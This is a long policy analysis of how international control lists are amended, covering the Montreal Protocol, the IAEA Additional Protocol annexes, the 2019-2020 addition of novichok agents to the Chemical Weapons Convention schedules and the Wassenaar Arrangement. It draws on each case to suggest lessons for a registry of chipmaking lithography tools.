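The Montreal Protocol's distinction between controlled and new chemicals is sensible. A state that has accepted controls on a chemical knows which of its industries use it and can foresee that the limits may tighten. A new chemical may affect an industry that nobody considered at ratification, so the state can decide whether to accept controls on it.

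On this distinction, a high-NA EUV scanner would count as a change to an existing entry, because it differs from earlier EUV machines mainly in its optics. An annex that listed "EUV scanners" would already cover it. If the annex listed specific models or limited the class to an NA of 0.33, the parties would have to revise the entry, but they could do so by adjustment. The adjustment would bind every member within about eight months if the depositary worked at its 1990s pace.

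Nanoimprint machines, which stamp the pattern into the coating, and electron-beam writers print without projecting light, so they would be a new class of tool. Under the Montreal rule, adding either would require a ratified amendment. If ratification were as slow as it was for the Kigali Amendment, the first states would start declaring such machines after more than two years, and some of the most important states might take six. A functional definition could avoid the wait, but members would have to accept a much wider duty at the start.

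Parameter thresholds blur the distinction between adjusting a control and adding items to the list. Suppose the annex covered scanners with a resolution of 20 nm or finer, calculated at a k1 of 0.3. That would include EUV scanners but exclude DUV immersion scanners, which reach about 43 nm. Moving the limit to 45 nm would change only one number, but it would bring in these older machines and many factories that had never had to declare anything. A treaty that allowed binding adjustments would need to cap how far each one could move a threshold, or states would fear that a majority could use adjustments to rewrite the list.

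### The consent objection and *NRDC v. EPA*

A state that joins a treaty with majority voting accepts duties that other governments may write later. Critics object that this is too little consent for a binding obligation, especially where a constitution gives the legislature a role in making treaties and laws. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit considered a version of this objection in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006).

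The case was about methyl bromide, a pesticide. In 1997 the Montreal parties had agreed, by an adjustment, to phase it out in developed countries by 2005. The protocol let them permit "critical uses" after that date. For 2005 they approved 8,942 tonnes of such uses in the United States, including up to 7,659 tonnes of new production and consumption. They also said governments should take existing stocks into account. The Natural Resources Defense Council argued that the US Environmental Protection Agency had broken these decisions by allowing the full amount of new production without subtracting existing stocks.

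The court ruled that the parties' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. It reasoned that treating them as law would mean either that Congress had handed lawmaking power to an international body or that the parties could amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. As an example, it said that if the members of a fuel-saving treaty later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, nobody would think American law had changed. It instead read the protocol as creating an "ongoing international political commitment".

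The ruling is narrow. Both sides agreed that the critical-use decisions were not adjustments, which Congress had written into the Clean Air Act by defining the protocol to include them. The court therefore did not test the rule that adjustments tightening the timetables bind all parties. Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, called the holding "precise and limited" and stressed that the decisions filled gaps in the treaty instead of interpreting its words.

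Lawyers also disputed the description of the decisions as political. *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, questioned that description in its title. A decision can bind the United States in its dealings with other states even when no American court will enforce it. *Delegation to International Treaty Organizations*, on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, pointed to potentially important consequences for how the country carries out its treaty commitments.

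One reply to the objection is that states consent to the procedure and its limits when they ratify. This is persuasive for adjustments, whose range is fairly predictable, but much less so for a power to add any technology. A legislature can also approve future changes in advance, as Congress did in 1990, and set limits on them. In 1998 Congress told the agency not to phase out methyl bromide faster than the protocol's timetable, as it stood that October, required, so a later tightening would not have changed the American schedule automatically. Opt-outs answer the objection more completely because no state has to accept an entry it rejects, but the list then differs among members.

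A lithography registry would rely heavily on domestic law, because companies own most scanners and a government needs legal authority to make them declare their machines. If American law referred only to the annex as it stood at ratification, a later entry could bind the United States internationally while its chipmakers had no duty under domestic law to report. An implementing law that covered future adjustments would close this gap, if Congress were willing to pass it.

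### Would states accept such rules where military power is at stake?

The environmental record gives some grounds for optimism. Every member of the United Nations, including rivals such as China, Russia and the United States, has joined the Montreal Protocol and accepted adjustments it could not refuse. But the stakes were mainly commercial, and the 1990 voting rule protected both developing and richer countries. A government that believes advanced chips will decide its military strength has much more to lose from an unwelcome vote.

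The Stockholm Convention looks less encouraging for a registry. The United States signed it in 2001 but has never ratified it. China and South Korea, which both have large chip industries, kept the right to ratify each change. Governments protected military uses even in an agreement about pollution. In 2025, when they listed medium-chain chlorinated paraffins (a group of industrial chemicals), they exempted paints for ammunition and several uses in defence equipment, some until 2041. The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose lists have their own amendment procedure, is a closer test of what states will accept in a security treaty.

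If drafters copied the Montreal Protocol's separate majorities, with one for states that build scanners and another for everyone else, one or two governments could block any change, because there are only two or three builders. The rule would then come close to the veto it was meant to replace. Among the rules reviewed here, an opt-out like the Stockholm Convention's seems the easiest for a major power to accept. The state with the new scanner could refuse to declare it, but the refusal would have to be public and specific, so the other members would know which machines were missing from the registry.

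## The nuclear safeguards annexes that were not updated after 1997

A list can stay out of date for decades even when it can be amended quickly. In May 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template for agreements that give inspectors more information and wider access than ordinary safeguards do. One of its two technical annexes was copied from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Trigger List, which the suppliers have revised many times since. The Board can change that annex without any state having to ratify the change, but it has never done so.

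The protocol is also the nearest nuclear precedent for a registry, because its annexes require states to make declarations but do not restrict trade. Mayhew (2022) explains in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* that the annexes are meant to give the IAEA a fuller picture of a state's nuclear activities.

### What states declare, and how inspectors use it

States choose whether to conclude an additional protocol, and it binds them once it is in force. By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had one, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The NPT's five nuclear-weapon states may choose which parts of the model protocol they apply.

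Annex I lists 15 activities, nearly all of them the manufacture of key equipment and materials. They include making rotor tubes for gas centrifuges, making nuclear-grade graphite and building hot cells, the shielded rooms in which operators handle radioactive material by remote control. Each year, a state describes the "scale of operations" at each location that does this work. Earlier drafts asked for annual production and capacity, but Brazil and Belgium objected that some of these figures were sensitive, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010). The negotiators settled on the looser phrase without discussing what it meant.

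Annex II is 42 pages long and describes equipment and materials for seven kinds of nuclear plant. Every quarter, a state reports each export of a listed item, with the quantity, the date and the place where the buyer intends to use it. The importing state confirms the delivery only if the IAEA asks.

In *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, Goodman and Stern describe how the IAEA uses these reports. Its analysts match one state's declared exports against another's imports and compare both with public trade data. If trade records show a shipment that the exporter did not declare, the agency can write to the state to ask for an explanation and, if necessary, ask to visit the location. The reports also give the agency information about states that have no protocol, because a supplier that has one must report what it sells to them. In some cases, analysts have used export dates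 to work out when an activity began or ended, and the result contradicted other information given to the agency.

A registry that recorded both the sale and the arrival of each scanner would be used mainly for the same cross-check. The check fails if the list omits that class of tool, because neither the seller nor the buyer then has anything to declare and inspectors see no mismatch to investigate.

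### The 1996 dispute over who should decide

In June 1996 the Board set up a committee to negotiate the protocol, and 61 states attended its first meetings that July, according to the IAEA. Most delegations accepted that the lists would need updating, but they disagreed about who should make the final decision. The IAEA's secretariat, its permanent staff, wanted the Board to decide alone. Under one secretariat draft, the Board could update the lists by a two-thirds majority, with immediate effect.

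Spain objected that parliaments might not accept decisions by a body on which their country did not always have a seat. It wanted the General Conference, the annual meeting of all IAEA members, to approve changes as well, and Brazil, Mexico and Turkey agreed. Egypt and Syria wanted each state to approve any change that would bind it. Finland suggested a 90-day opt-out much like the one in CITES. Germany warned that requiring individual acceptance would be cumbersome and leave states with different obligations.

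In October 1996, Belgium proposed the compromise to avoid what it called an "à la carte" protocol. The Board would still make the decision, but it would first take advice from a committee of experts open to every IAEA member. States without a Board seat would have a say in the drafting but could not veto the result.

This became Article 16.b. The Board may amend either annex on the advice of an open-ended working group of experts that it sets up, and the change takes effect four months after the Board adopts it. The draft said three months, and Germany asked for four. The amendment applies simultaneously to every additional protocol based on the model, and states have no right to refuse it. As written, this procedure is faster than an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol and just as binding.

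The rule is weaker in practice than it appears. The Board agreed that the working groups would follow the Board's established practice, which Goodman and Stern expect to mean consensus unless the participants decide otherwise. One objector could therefore probably block a recommendation, although the experts could still send the Board a set of options.

Negotiators also relied on future amendments to settle a dispute about tritium, a form of hydrogen used to increase the yield of nuclear weapons. Algeria, Australia, Austria and New Zealand wanted states to declare the facilities that recover it, while Canada, France and Japan opposed this. The chairman left out the items that lacked enough support and pointed out that the Board could amend the annex later. States still have no duty to declare tritium facilities. If the drafters of a lithography treaty leave a disputed tool class for a later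 amendment, it may never be added.

### One list, two histories

The copying began in 1993, before the protocol. After inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the secretariat proposed a voluntary reporting scheme for exports of nuclear equipment. States would use the suppliers' Trigger List "as amended from time to time", so each revision by the suppliers would have carried over automatically. The Board endorsed the list for convenience only and required its own approval for any change. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries that had no part in the suppliers' group, had asked for this condition. The coalition also wanted it understood that using the list did not mean approving of the suppliers' group.

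The arrangement worked at first. The secretariat proposed an update in October 1994, and the Board approved it in December. A second proposal, in February 1996, adopted the suppliers' new specification for nuclear-grade graphite, and the Board approved it in March. The list for the voluntary scheme has not changed since.

The protocol's negotiators adopted this list as Annex II with little debate. Goodman and Stern trace its content to the suppliers' list of April 1994, while Rosenthal and colleagues say it matches the October 1995 version. The difference is small, and the two accounts may be compatible if the annex combines the 1994 text with the later graphite specification.

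From then on, the two lists diverged. The suppliers' guidelines went from their second revision in 1995 to their fourteenth in 2019, while the annex did not change. *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023), a summary of an expert panel, lists ten entries that the suppliers added and Annex II lacks.

| Year the suppliers added it | Entries missing from Annex II | Years missing by the end of 2026 |
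|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Reactor internals, heat exchangers, neutron detectors, heavy water upgrade systems | 29 |
| 2000 | Systems for converting uranium dioxide to uranium tetrachloride | 26 |
| 2007 | Special shut-off and control valves for enrichment plants | 19 |
| 2013 | External thermal shields, neutron measurement systems for reprocessing, solidification or liquefaction stations, ammonia synthesis converters for heavy water | 13 |

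The valves regulate the flow of uranium gas through a centrifuge plant. Members of the suppliers' group have controlled exports of these valves since 2007, but their protocols do not require them to tell the IAEA about sales. Annex II also omits the uranium conversion systems that make uranium tetrachloride, even though it covers much of the equipment for electromagnetic enrichment, which needs that compound.

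Outdated definitions cause problems, as do missing entries. The annex identifies reactor coolant pumps partly by an American engineering standard that has been revised since 1997. *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2023) notes that exporters who follow the newer standard may report too few pumps or too many. Most Annex I activities are also defined using Annex II. When the suppliers widened the range of centrifuge rotor diameters in 2013, the old range stayed in Annex II and continued to limit which rotor factories states must declare.

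Copying the current Trigger List would fix only part of this. In the 2022 study, Mayhew considered 38 technologies and chose 12 as examples of gaps in the annexes. Five of the 12 match entries in the table. Others, such as facilities that use particle accelerators to drive nuclear reactions, would need new wording in Annex I, which has no equivalent in the Trigger List. A review might also remove items. Nuclear-grade graphite, for example, has become much easier to obtain since 1997, so inspectors may no longer learn much from reports about it.

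### Attempts since 1997

The only serious attempt to start a review came in a committee that the Board created in 2005 to find ways to strengthen safeguards. In 2006 the secretariat suggested that this committee recommend a working group on the annexes. The committee met six times in two years and could not agree on any recommendations. By 2023, as Goodman and Stern noted, nobody had formally proposed amending either annex.

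There is no public sign of an update between 2024 and late 2026 either. In its August 2025 report, the IAEA recorded new signatures and entries into force for additional protocols but no change to the annexes. In May 2025, 47 states and the European Union submitted a working paper for the NPT review. The paper, the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Strengthening the International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards* (2025), called for more states to adopt the protocol and for better cooperation with inspectors. It did not recommend updating the annexes, although many of the countries that submitted it belong to the suppliers' group and had helped to revise the other list.

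### Why the copy stayed frozen

The two lists have the same origin and cover much of the same equipment. The suppliers had already written the entries missing from the annexes, so governments did not lack the technical knowledge to update them. Slow ratification was not the obstacle either, because amendments under Article 16.b do not require ratification.

One likely reason the annexes were not updated is that Article 16.b sets no timetable for reviewing them, whereas the suppliers meet every year. But the voluntary scheme had no timetable either, and the Board amended that scheme's list twice in about its first three years.

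Both of those amendments began with a proposal from the secretariat. The secretariat has not proposed further changes to the voluntary list since the Board approved the protocol. The Board promised only to convene experts on the annexes whenever someone proposed an amendment, and nobody has a duty to propose one. The panel that Sevini and colleagues summarise observed that the secretariat and the member states would each prefer the other to act first.

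The suppliers' group also depends on a member choosing to raise a problem, but its members have more reason to do so, because a gap in their list can cost their own companies sales. A gap in a reporting list mainly hurts the inspectors, and filling it gives companies and officials more paperwork. A lithography registry would have the same imbalance, because a chipmaker gains nothing when its government adds another machine to the declaration.

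Many specialists say that amending the annexes would be politically difficult. Some governments worry that an amendment would force them to change their own laws, and states outside the suppliers' group could object to copying its list into the annexes again. These reasons for reluctance are plausible, but there is little evidence for them. The committee of 2005 to 2007 failed on every subject, so its failure does not show any particular hostility to updating the annexes. No state has yet had to accept or reject a specific amendment.

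The delay itself also seems to have caused part of the political difficulty. Mayhew warns that if the procedure goes unused for long enough, invoking it becomes a political act. Goodman and Stern likewise write that a process meant to be simple has come to look like a significant hurdle because so much time has passed. This cannot explain why the annexes were not updated in the first few years, when the procedure was new. Governments may then have been more concerned with bringing additional protocols into force, which only 66 states had done by May 2005.

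Doubt about the benefit of an update may matter just as much. The case for one rests on examples of what inspectors could learn, and nobody has published an estimate of how often they have missed something important because an item was not listed. States also fail to report some items that are already listed, especially components of larger plants, so better compliance with the existing list might help inspectors more than new entries would.

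The IAEA has been much more forceful about another outdated text, the small quantities protocol, which suspends many reporting duties for states with little nuclear material. The Board revised the protocol's standard wording in 2005, and the agency now says that it cannot draw safeguards conclusions for states that still use the original. This consequence is easy to understand, and only 13 states still had the old version in June 2025. But each state had to agree to the new wording separately, and the change was still incomplete after 20 years, which is the kind of delay Article 16.b was designed to avoid.

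It is impossible to say how much each cause contributed, because the two lists differ in too many ways. Unlike the suppliers' group, the IAEA has many members that only buy nuclear equipment, and a change to the annexes would be legally binding. The voluntary scheme's list stopped being updated at about the same time, although the Board could amend it without a working group. This suggests that the expert procedure was not the only obstacle, but the comparison is weak because mandatory reports under the protocol had largely replaced the scheme, so there was less reason to maintain its list. By 2022, 35 states and the European Union had committed to take part in the scheme, but few states were sending reports.

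### Proposed remedies

Goodman and Stern suggest that the IAEA secretariat explain what it would gain from an update, as two papers at the agency's 2022 safeguards symposium had also urged. The secretariat could ask national support programmes, through which governments give the agency technical help, whether the old list leaves significant gaps in coverage of nuclear trade and whether the latest Trigger List would fill them.

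In a paper for the same symposium, Mayhew proposed that the Board review the annexes regularly, whether or not it intends to change anything. If the first review went well, the Board could turn the working group into a standing or semi-permanent body. Mayhew also advised the experts to keep national capitals informed throughout, since Board members are unlikely to approve recommendations they have never seen. Regular reviews would provide the missing timetable and make each discussion less of a political event, but the experts could still disagree and fail to produce a proposal.

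The panel summarised by Sevini and colleagues preferred to begin informally. The secretariat would first talk with a few countries that hold the technology, gradually bring in others, and ask the Board to invoke Article 16 only once support was broad. The panel considered matching Annex II to the current Trigger List a relatively easy first step. An informal start would reduce the risk of a public failure like that of 2005 to 2007, but starting with the technology holders could confirm the suspicion that suppliers write the rules for everyone else. This approach also sets no deadline, and the annexes came to be neglected because there was no deadline for updating them.

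A lithography treaty could be firmer on both points by requiring its secretariat to propose an updated list every two years and its members to accept or reject each entry by a fixed date. Governments could still vote the changes down, but they could not avoid the question by waiting for someone else to raise it.

Goodman and Stern also suggest reviving the voluntary scheme and updating its list first, as a step towards deciding on Annex II. Voluntary reporting has led to binding rules before. In 1992 the Board would not endorse a universal duty to report exports, so willing states began reporting voluntarily. Five years later the protocol made such reports binding on the states that adopted it. Willing members of a lithography treaty could likewise declare a new scanner while the others were still arguing over the annex. The registry would be incomplete in the meantime, and the state with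 the most machines might be the last to volunteer.

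## The first change to the chemical weapons schedules, 2018 to 2020

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) can change its lists of chemicals, called schedules, without ratifying the change. The schedules came into force with the treaty in April 1997 and stayed the same until June 2020, when a group of nerve agents known as novichoks was added. The members agreed to this by consensus, even though the United Kingdom and its allies had accused Russia, another member, of attempting a murder with one of these agents.

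### What the schedules do

The schedules sort chemicals by how much peaceful use they have. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no use except as weapons, including mustard gas, a few toxins, and nerve agents such as sarin and VX. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry uses in smaller quantities, and Schedule 3 covers those it makes in bulk.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the treaty. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* gives the criteria for each schedule. The Schedule 1 criteria cover whether anyone has developed or used the chemical as a weapon, whether its structure is closely related to that of a listed agent, and whether it has any real peaceful use.

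Listing a chemical creates a duty to report it and to admit inspectors. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* guidance for companies, a site must declare a Schedule 3 chemical if it makes more than 30 tonnes in a year, and the OPCW can inspect the site if it makes more than 200 tonnes. For Schedule 2, the declaration threshold is between 1 kg and 1 tonne, depending on the chemical, and inspections start at ten times that amount (UK government, 2025).

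Schedule 1 is much stricter. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a state may have one small production facility, one facility for research on protection, and others for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. It must give the OPCW each facility's location and a detailed description, 180 days before a new one opens. Every year it must report what each facility did, what it plans to do, and any transfers of the chemicals to other states. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt (Costanzi and Koblentz, *Updating the CWC*, 2020).

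Article II of the convention, not the schedules, defines a chemical weapon. Its general-purpose criterion treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Using an unlisted nerve agent to kill someone was therefore already illegal in 2018. The nuclear suppliers' catch-all rule also depends on intended use, but it only guides export decisions, whereas the CWC criterion bans the weapon itself.

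### Article XV, step by step

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a slow, difficult procedure for amending the main text and a faster one for changing the schedules. To amend the main text, a third of the members must support holding a special conference. A majority of all members must then vote in favour with none against, and every state that voted yes must ratify the change.

Paragraph 4 sends all changes to the schedules through the faster procedure, a simplified amendment. For most other parts of the annexes, that procedure is available only for administrative or technical changes. The negotiators thus decided in advance that adding an entirely new class of chemical would follow the same steps as a small correction. The Montreal Protocol handles this differently.

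Paragraph 5 sets out those steps. A member sends its proposal to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW and promptly passes it to all members and to the Executive Council, a smaller group of member states. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate the consequences. The Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend that the members adopt or reject it, so the two periods overlap. Members then have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation becomes the decision. An approved change takes effect for every member 180 days after the Director-General gives notice of the approval, unless the Council or the Conference chooses a different period.

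If everyone uses the full time and nobody objects, this takes 90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days, plus a few days for sending notices.

If a member objects, the proposal goes to the next session of the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members. Under Article VIII, the Conference can decide a matter of substance by a two-thirds vote if it fails to reach consensus, so one state can delay a change for months but cannot veto it. A member can also object to a rejection, which brings the rejected proposal before the Conference. Once the members have approved a change, no state can opt out of it.

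### Why the agents were missing from the list

Soviet chemists developed the novichoks during the Cold War. Costanzi and Koblentz write that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not raise them in the treaty negotiations. Those governments feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of weapon. When the convention opened for signature in 1993, Schedule 1 did not include the novichoks.

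The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered Novichok nerve agents in 2011. According to Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, a 2022 study for the UN's disarmament research institute, the chemical structures then available in books and articles contradicted one another, and nobody could confirm that any of them were the Soviet agents. Many of the structures had no experimental data.

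The board had little more information in 2018, when the Director-General asked it to look again. It found no verifiable data on how toxic the agents were, how to detect them or how to treat victims. The Director-General also asked member states for information, but only Russia publicly acknowledged responding. It sent scientific papers and patents that others had already cited in political arguments about who invented the agents. The board did establish that the families of agents it reviewed had no known commercial use, and it recommended that member states consider changing the schedules.

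The board could not make governments share what they knew, so meeting more often would not have helped it much. Lithography experts would face the same difficulty if a state kept the performance of its first domestic EUV scanner secret.

The board and the OPCW's staff could not start the procedure either, because Article XV lets only member states propose changes. Guatemala asked about a schedule change on 4 April 2018. Two weeks later, Italy called on the OPCW's staff and experts to propose measures, and Russia suggested that the Director-General prepare a draft decision. According to Kelle, those who called for a change did not fully appreciate that a state had to make a formal request. The first proposal came more than six months after Guatemala's question.

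### Two rival proposals

The attack that prompted these discussions took place on 4 March 2018 in Salisbury, England. It targeted Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter, who both survived. On 30 June a couple in nearby Amesbury were exposed to the agent through a discarded perfume bottle, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Russia has denied involvement. A British inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Russia was responsible for Sturgess's death, as the UK ambassador to the OPCW told the Council in March 2026 (Rampling, in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*).

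On 16 October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of novichoks to the schedules. Russia submitted its own package of five groups of chemicals on 29 November, the date given in the Conference decision in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023). Some of Russia's chemicals overlapped with those in the joint proposal, and others were carbamates, a different kind of nerve agent that the United States had researched during the Cold War but never turned into weapons.

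The Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not oppose it. On 25 February the Council rejected the Russian package. The Director-General had found that one of the five groups did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and because Russia had submitted all five together, the other four failed with it.

On 9 April, 85 days into the 90-day objection period, Russia objected to the approval of the joint proposal. Burundi objected the same day to the rejection of the Russian package, so both texts went to the Conference. Russia then offered to merge them, but the three sponsors of the joint proposal refused. In September, Russia dropped the disputed group. The Conference adopted both proposals on 27 November with a single strike of the gavel. According to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule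 amendment decision(s)* (2019), a daily report from the meeting, no delegation asked to speak and the room applauded.

| Date | Step | Days since the joint proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | Three states submit the joint proposal | 0 |
| 14 December 2018 | Director-General's evaluation | 59 |
| 14 January 2019 | Council recommends the joint proposal | 90 |
| 25 February 2019 | Council rejects the Russian package | 132 |
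| 9 April 2019 | Russia and Burundi object | 175 |
| 27 November 2019 | Conference adopts both proposals | 407 |
| 10 December 2019 | Director-General notifies members | 420 |
| 7 June 2020 | Changes enter into force | 600 |

The last two dates come from the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). Kelle dates the entry into force to 20 June, but the OPCW's notices all give 7 June.

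Without objections, the joint proposal could have taken effect around 11 October 2019. The objections delayed the change by about 240 days, most of which the members spent waiting for the annual session. The delay had some benefit, since Russia ended up supporting the change and the list gained two entries that the joint proposal lacked.

The final text covered agents from both Soviet and American research, which probably made it easier for both governments to accept. Agreement was also easier because nobody was selling the chemicals. If a company had a new chipmaking scanner to sell, its government would have more reason to use every delay the rules allow.

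### Why the members listed families

The joint proposal describes two families of molecules. Each has a fixed core and four positions where a carbon chain of up to ten atoms can vary in length and shape. The Russian version of the same two families allowed chains of only one or two atoms and covered seven molecules.

By Kelle's figures, the joint version is much broader. A chain of one to ten carbon atoms can take 879 forms. Two of the four positions can hold any of these or a single hydrogen atom, giving 880 options each. The other two positions are interchangeable, so together they allow 879 × 880 / 2 = 386,760 combinations. The total is 880 × 880 × 386,760, or about 300 billion molecules, excluding variants with rings or salts.

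Nobody has made more than a tiny fraction of the chemicals covered. The wording is broad so that a chemist cannot avoid the entry by lengthening one chain in a molecule. The criteria for Schedule 1 support this approach because they count a close structural relationship to a listed agent as a reason for listing. The wording may also have protected secrets. Diplomats said that the Salisbury agent belonged to one of the families, but the proposal did not identify the agent, and the example molecules it gave had not appeared in the open literature on novichoks.

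Russia objected that some members of such large families might not be very toxic, and that two families might still be too few. The second objection was sound, and independent researchers raised it about both proposals. In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz warned that one of the new entries, which came from the Russian package, named only one molecule. They recommended listing its whole family, along with a related family that neither proposal had included.

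Four months later, and less than three months after the amendment took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Laboratories working for the OPCW found that the agent was not on any schedule, although its structure combined features of the single-molecule entry and one of the new families.

### Since 2020

No further proposal to change the schedules seems to have followed. *OPCW institutional documents*, the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue of the agency's papers, lists none among the papers from mid-September to early November 2026. The Scientific Advisory Board did hear a talk on expanding the schedules in 2022, according to an agenda (OPCW, 2022). In 2024 it was still asking for a workshop where states could share information about the chemicals they had added in 2019 (OPCW, 2024).

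Another unlisted poison came before the Council in March 2026. Five European governments had concluded that epibatidine, a toxin first found in frogs, killed Navalny in a Russian prison in 2024. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) said that any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon if someone uses it to kill or harm people, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. The general-purpose criterion therefore covered epibatidine without any change to the list.

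The OPCW also keeps a database of measurements that helps laboratories identify chemicals, and it is easier to extend than the schedules. *Lists of Newly Validated Data on Non-Scheduled Chemicals* (OPCW, 2025) is a Council decision on adding data about chemicals outside the schedules. According to the decision, reviewers chose in 2024 to re-examine about 350 more sets of such data. A lithography inspectorate could keep a similar file on unlisted machines, so that its staff would recognise a new scanner before members had agreed that anyone must declare it.

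### How useful are lists?

Kelle, who worked at the OPCW until 2019, regards the Navalny case of 2020 as proof that no list of chemicals can be complete. The study recommends that members reaffirm the general-purpose criterion and look for ways to detect unfamiliar chemicals without a list. It also points out that lists that define chemicals by family are hard to apply in practice, because many of the officials who must compare a molecule with the description are not chemists. Software could do the comparison for them if governments agreed on how to test and approve it.

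Kelle accepts that the schedules are useful for verification, which answers much of the criticism. A ban based on purpose works well after a poisoning, when investigators have a victim and a sample, but it sets no reporting deadline for laboratories and gives inspectors no particular chemical to look for. The amendment appears to have led to declarations. The 2024 edition of the OPCW's handbook of declared chemicals includes 84 from the new Schedule 1 entries, according to *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention.

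A registry of chipmaking tools needs its list even more than the CWC does, because it must include a scanner regardless of what its owner uses it to make. But the treaty could also include a purpose-based rule that bans unapproved production of AI chips on any machine. Inspectors would still know less about an unlisted scanner, but its owner could not use the omission as a legal defence.

The CWC has another safeguard that suits chipmaking well. It requires plants that make certain organic chemicals outside the schedules to file declarations and accept inspections, because their equipment is versatile enough to make other things (UK government, 2016). A treaty could likewise require every fab above a certain size to file a declaration describing all its patterning equipment, listed or not. A new printing method at a known site would then appear in the site's next declaration, but the rule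 would not reveal secret fabs.

Listing by family would work only partly for chipmaking tools. An entry for all EUV scanners would work much like a chemical family. DUV immersion scanners are harder to divide this way because an upgrade can change whether a scanner fits an entry's description, whereas a given molecule either fits or does not. Listing all DUV immersion scanners would avoid that problem. For a registry, such a broad entry would mostly mean more paperwork and more confidential data to protect, a lighter burden than a ban would impose.

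### The months before and after a listing takes effect

The change bound every member on 7 June 2020, but countries updated their national rules at different times. The trade publication ChemLinked (2020) reported that China's industry ministry had published a matching draft of its own list on 9 January, five months earlier. The Canada Treaty Series lists 5 February 2021 as the date of entry into force for Canada, one of the sponsors, which suggests that implementation there lagged by about eight months.

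The convention also set no deadline for declarations from facilities that were already working with the newly listed chemicals but had never had to declare themselves. The OPCW's staff used the annual reporting cycle to work out a deadline of 2 October 2020, 117 days after the change took effect. A lithography treaty could set such a deadline in advance for scanners already in use.

Member states did not have to declare a facility that no longer existed on 7 June 2020, according to Costanzi and Koblentz. They give the example of Shikhany, the Soviet research centre where chemists first developed novichoks, according to former Soviet weapons scientists. In April 2018, before anyone had formally proposed the new entries, Russia announced that it would demolish the site. Under a lithography treaty, a scanner's owner could similarly sell or dismantle the machine before a new entry took effect.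 To prevent this, the treaty could apply each new entry to every machine that a member held on the day of the proposal, and require the member to account for any it no longer had.

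## The Wassenaar list and the deadlock after 2022

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, including Russia, that coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Unlike the nuclear and chemical lists, its list already covers lithography machines. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several proposed additions have stalled, apparently including one for DUV immersion scanners. The European Union and the United Kingdom have written those additions into their own law instead. In 2019, by contrast, Russia and the governments that accused it of using a nerve agent still agreed on new entries for the chemical weapons schedules.

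### How the list changes

The Arrangement succeeded COCOM, a committee of 17 mostly Western states that restricted sales of sensitive goods to communist countries until it closed in March 1994. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, governments agreed on the successor in December 1995 and adopted its founding document in July 1996. Russia, Ukraine and the United States were among the 33 founders, and India became the 42nd member in December 2017.

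China is the most important non-member. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a 2026 South China Morning Post article, quotes a diplomatic source in Vienna who said that China had never applied to join. If it did, all 42 members would have to agree to admit it.

Member governments propose changes, and their technical specialists discuss them in the Experts Group. The Netherlands, ASML's home country, has chaired this group since January 2025. The plenary of all members normally meets in Vienna each December. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it needs consensus to adopt a change. Members have updated the lists almost every year since 1996. In 2020 they cancelled their meetings because of the pandemic, and the 2019 lists stayed in force.

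The Arrangement is not based on a treaty and has no means of enforcement. An entry gains legal force only when a government copies it into national law, and even then exporters just have to apply for a licence. EUV scanners were already on the list in 2018, when the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered one from ASML. The United States had no power to stop the sale and, according to reports cited by The Star, lobbied the Dutch government to refuse a licence.

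Members are supposed to implement changes "as soon as possible", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013). The table shows how long the United States took after five plenaries.

| Plenary | US rule | Months between |
|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | 2 July 2012 | 7 |
| December 2012 | 20 June 2013 | 6 |
| December 2014 | 21 May 2015 | 5 |
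| December 2017 | 24 October 2018 | 10 |
| December 2018 (remaining changes) | 11 September 2020 | 21 |

The last two dates come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) and its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020). The United States has generally implemented Wassenaar changes faster than changes to the nuclear lists, where its quickest rules took 14 months. But some Wassenaar changes took much longer. The July 2012 rule also completed changes to camera entries that members had begun to agree in December 2007, more than four years earlier.

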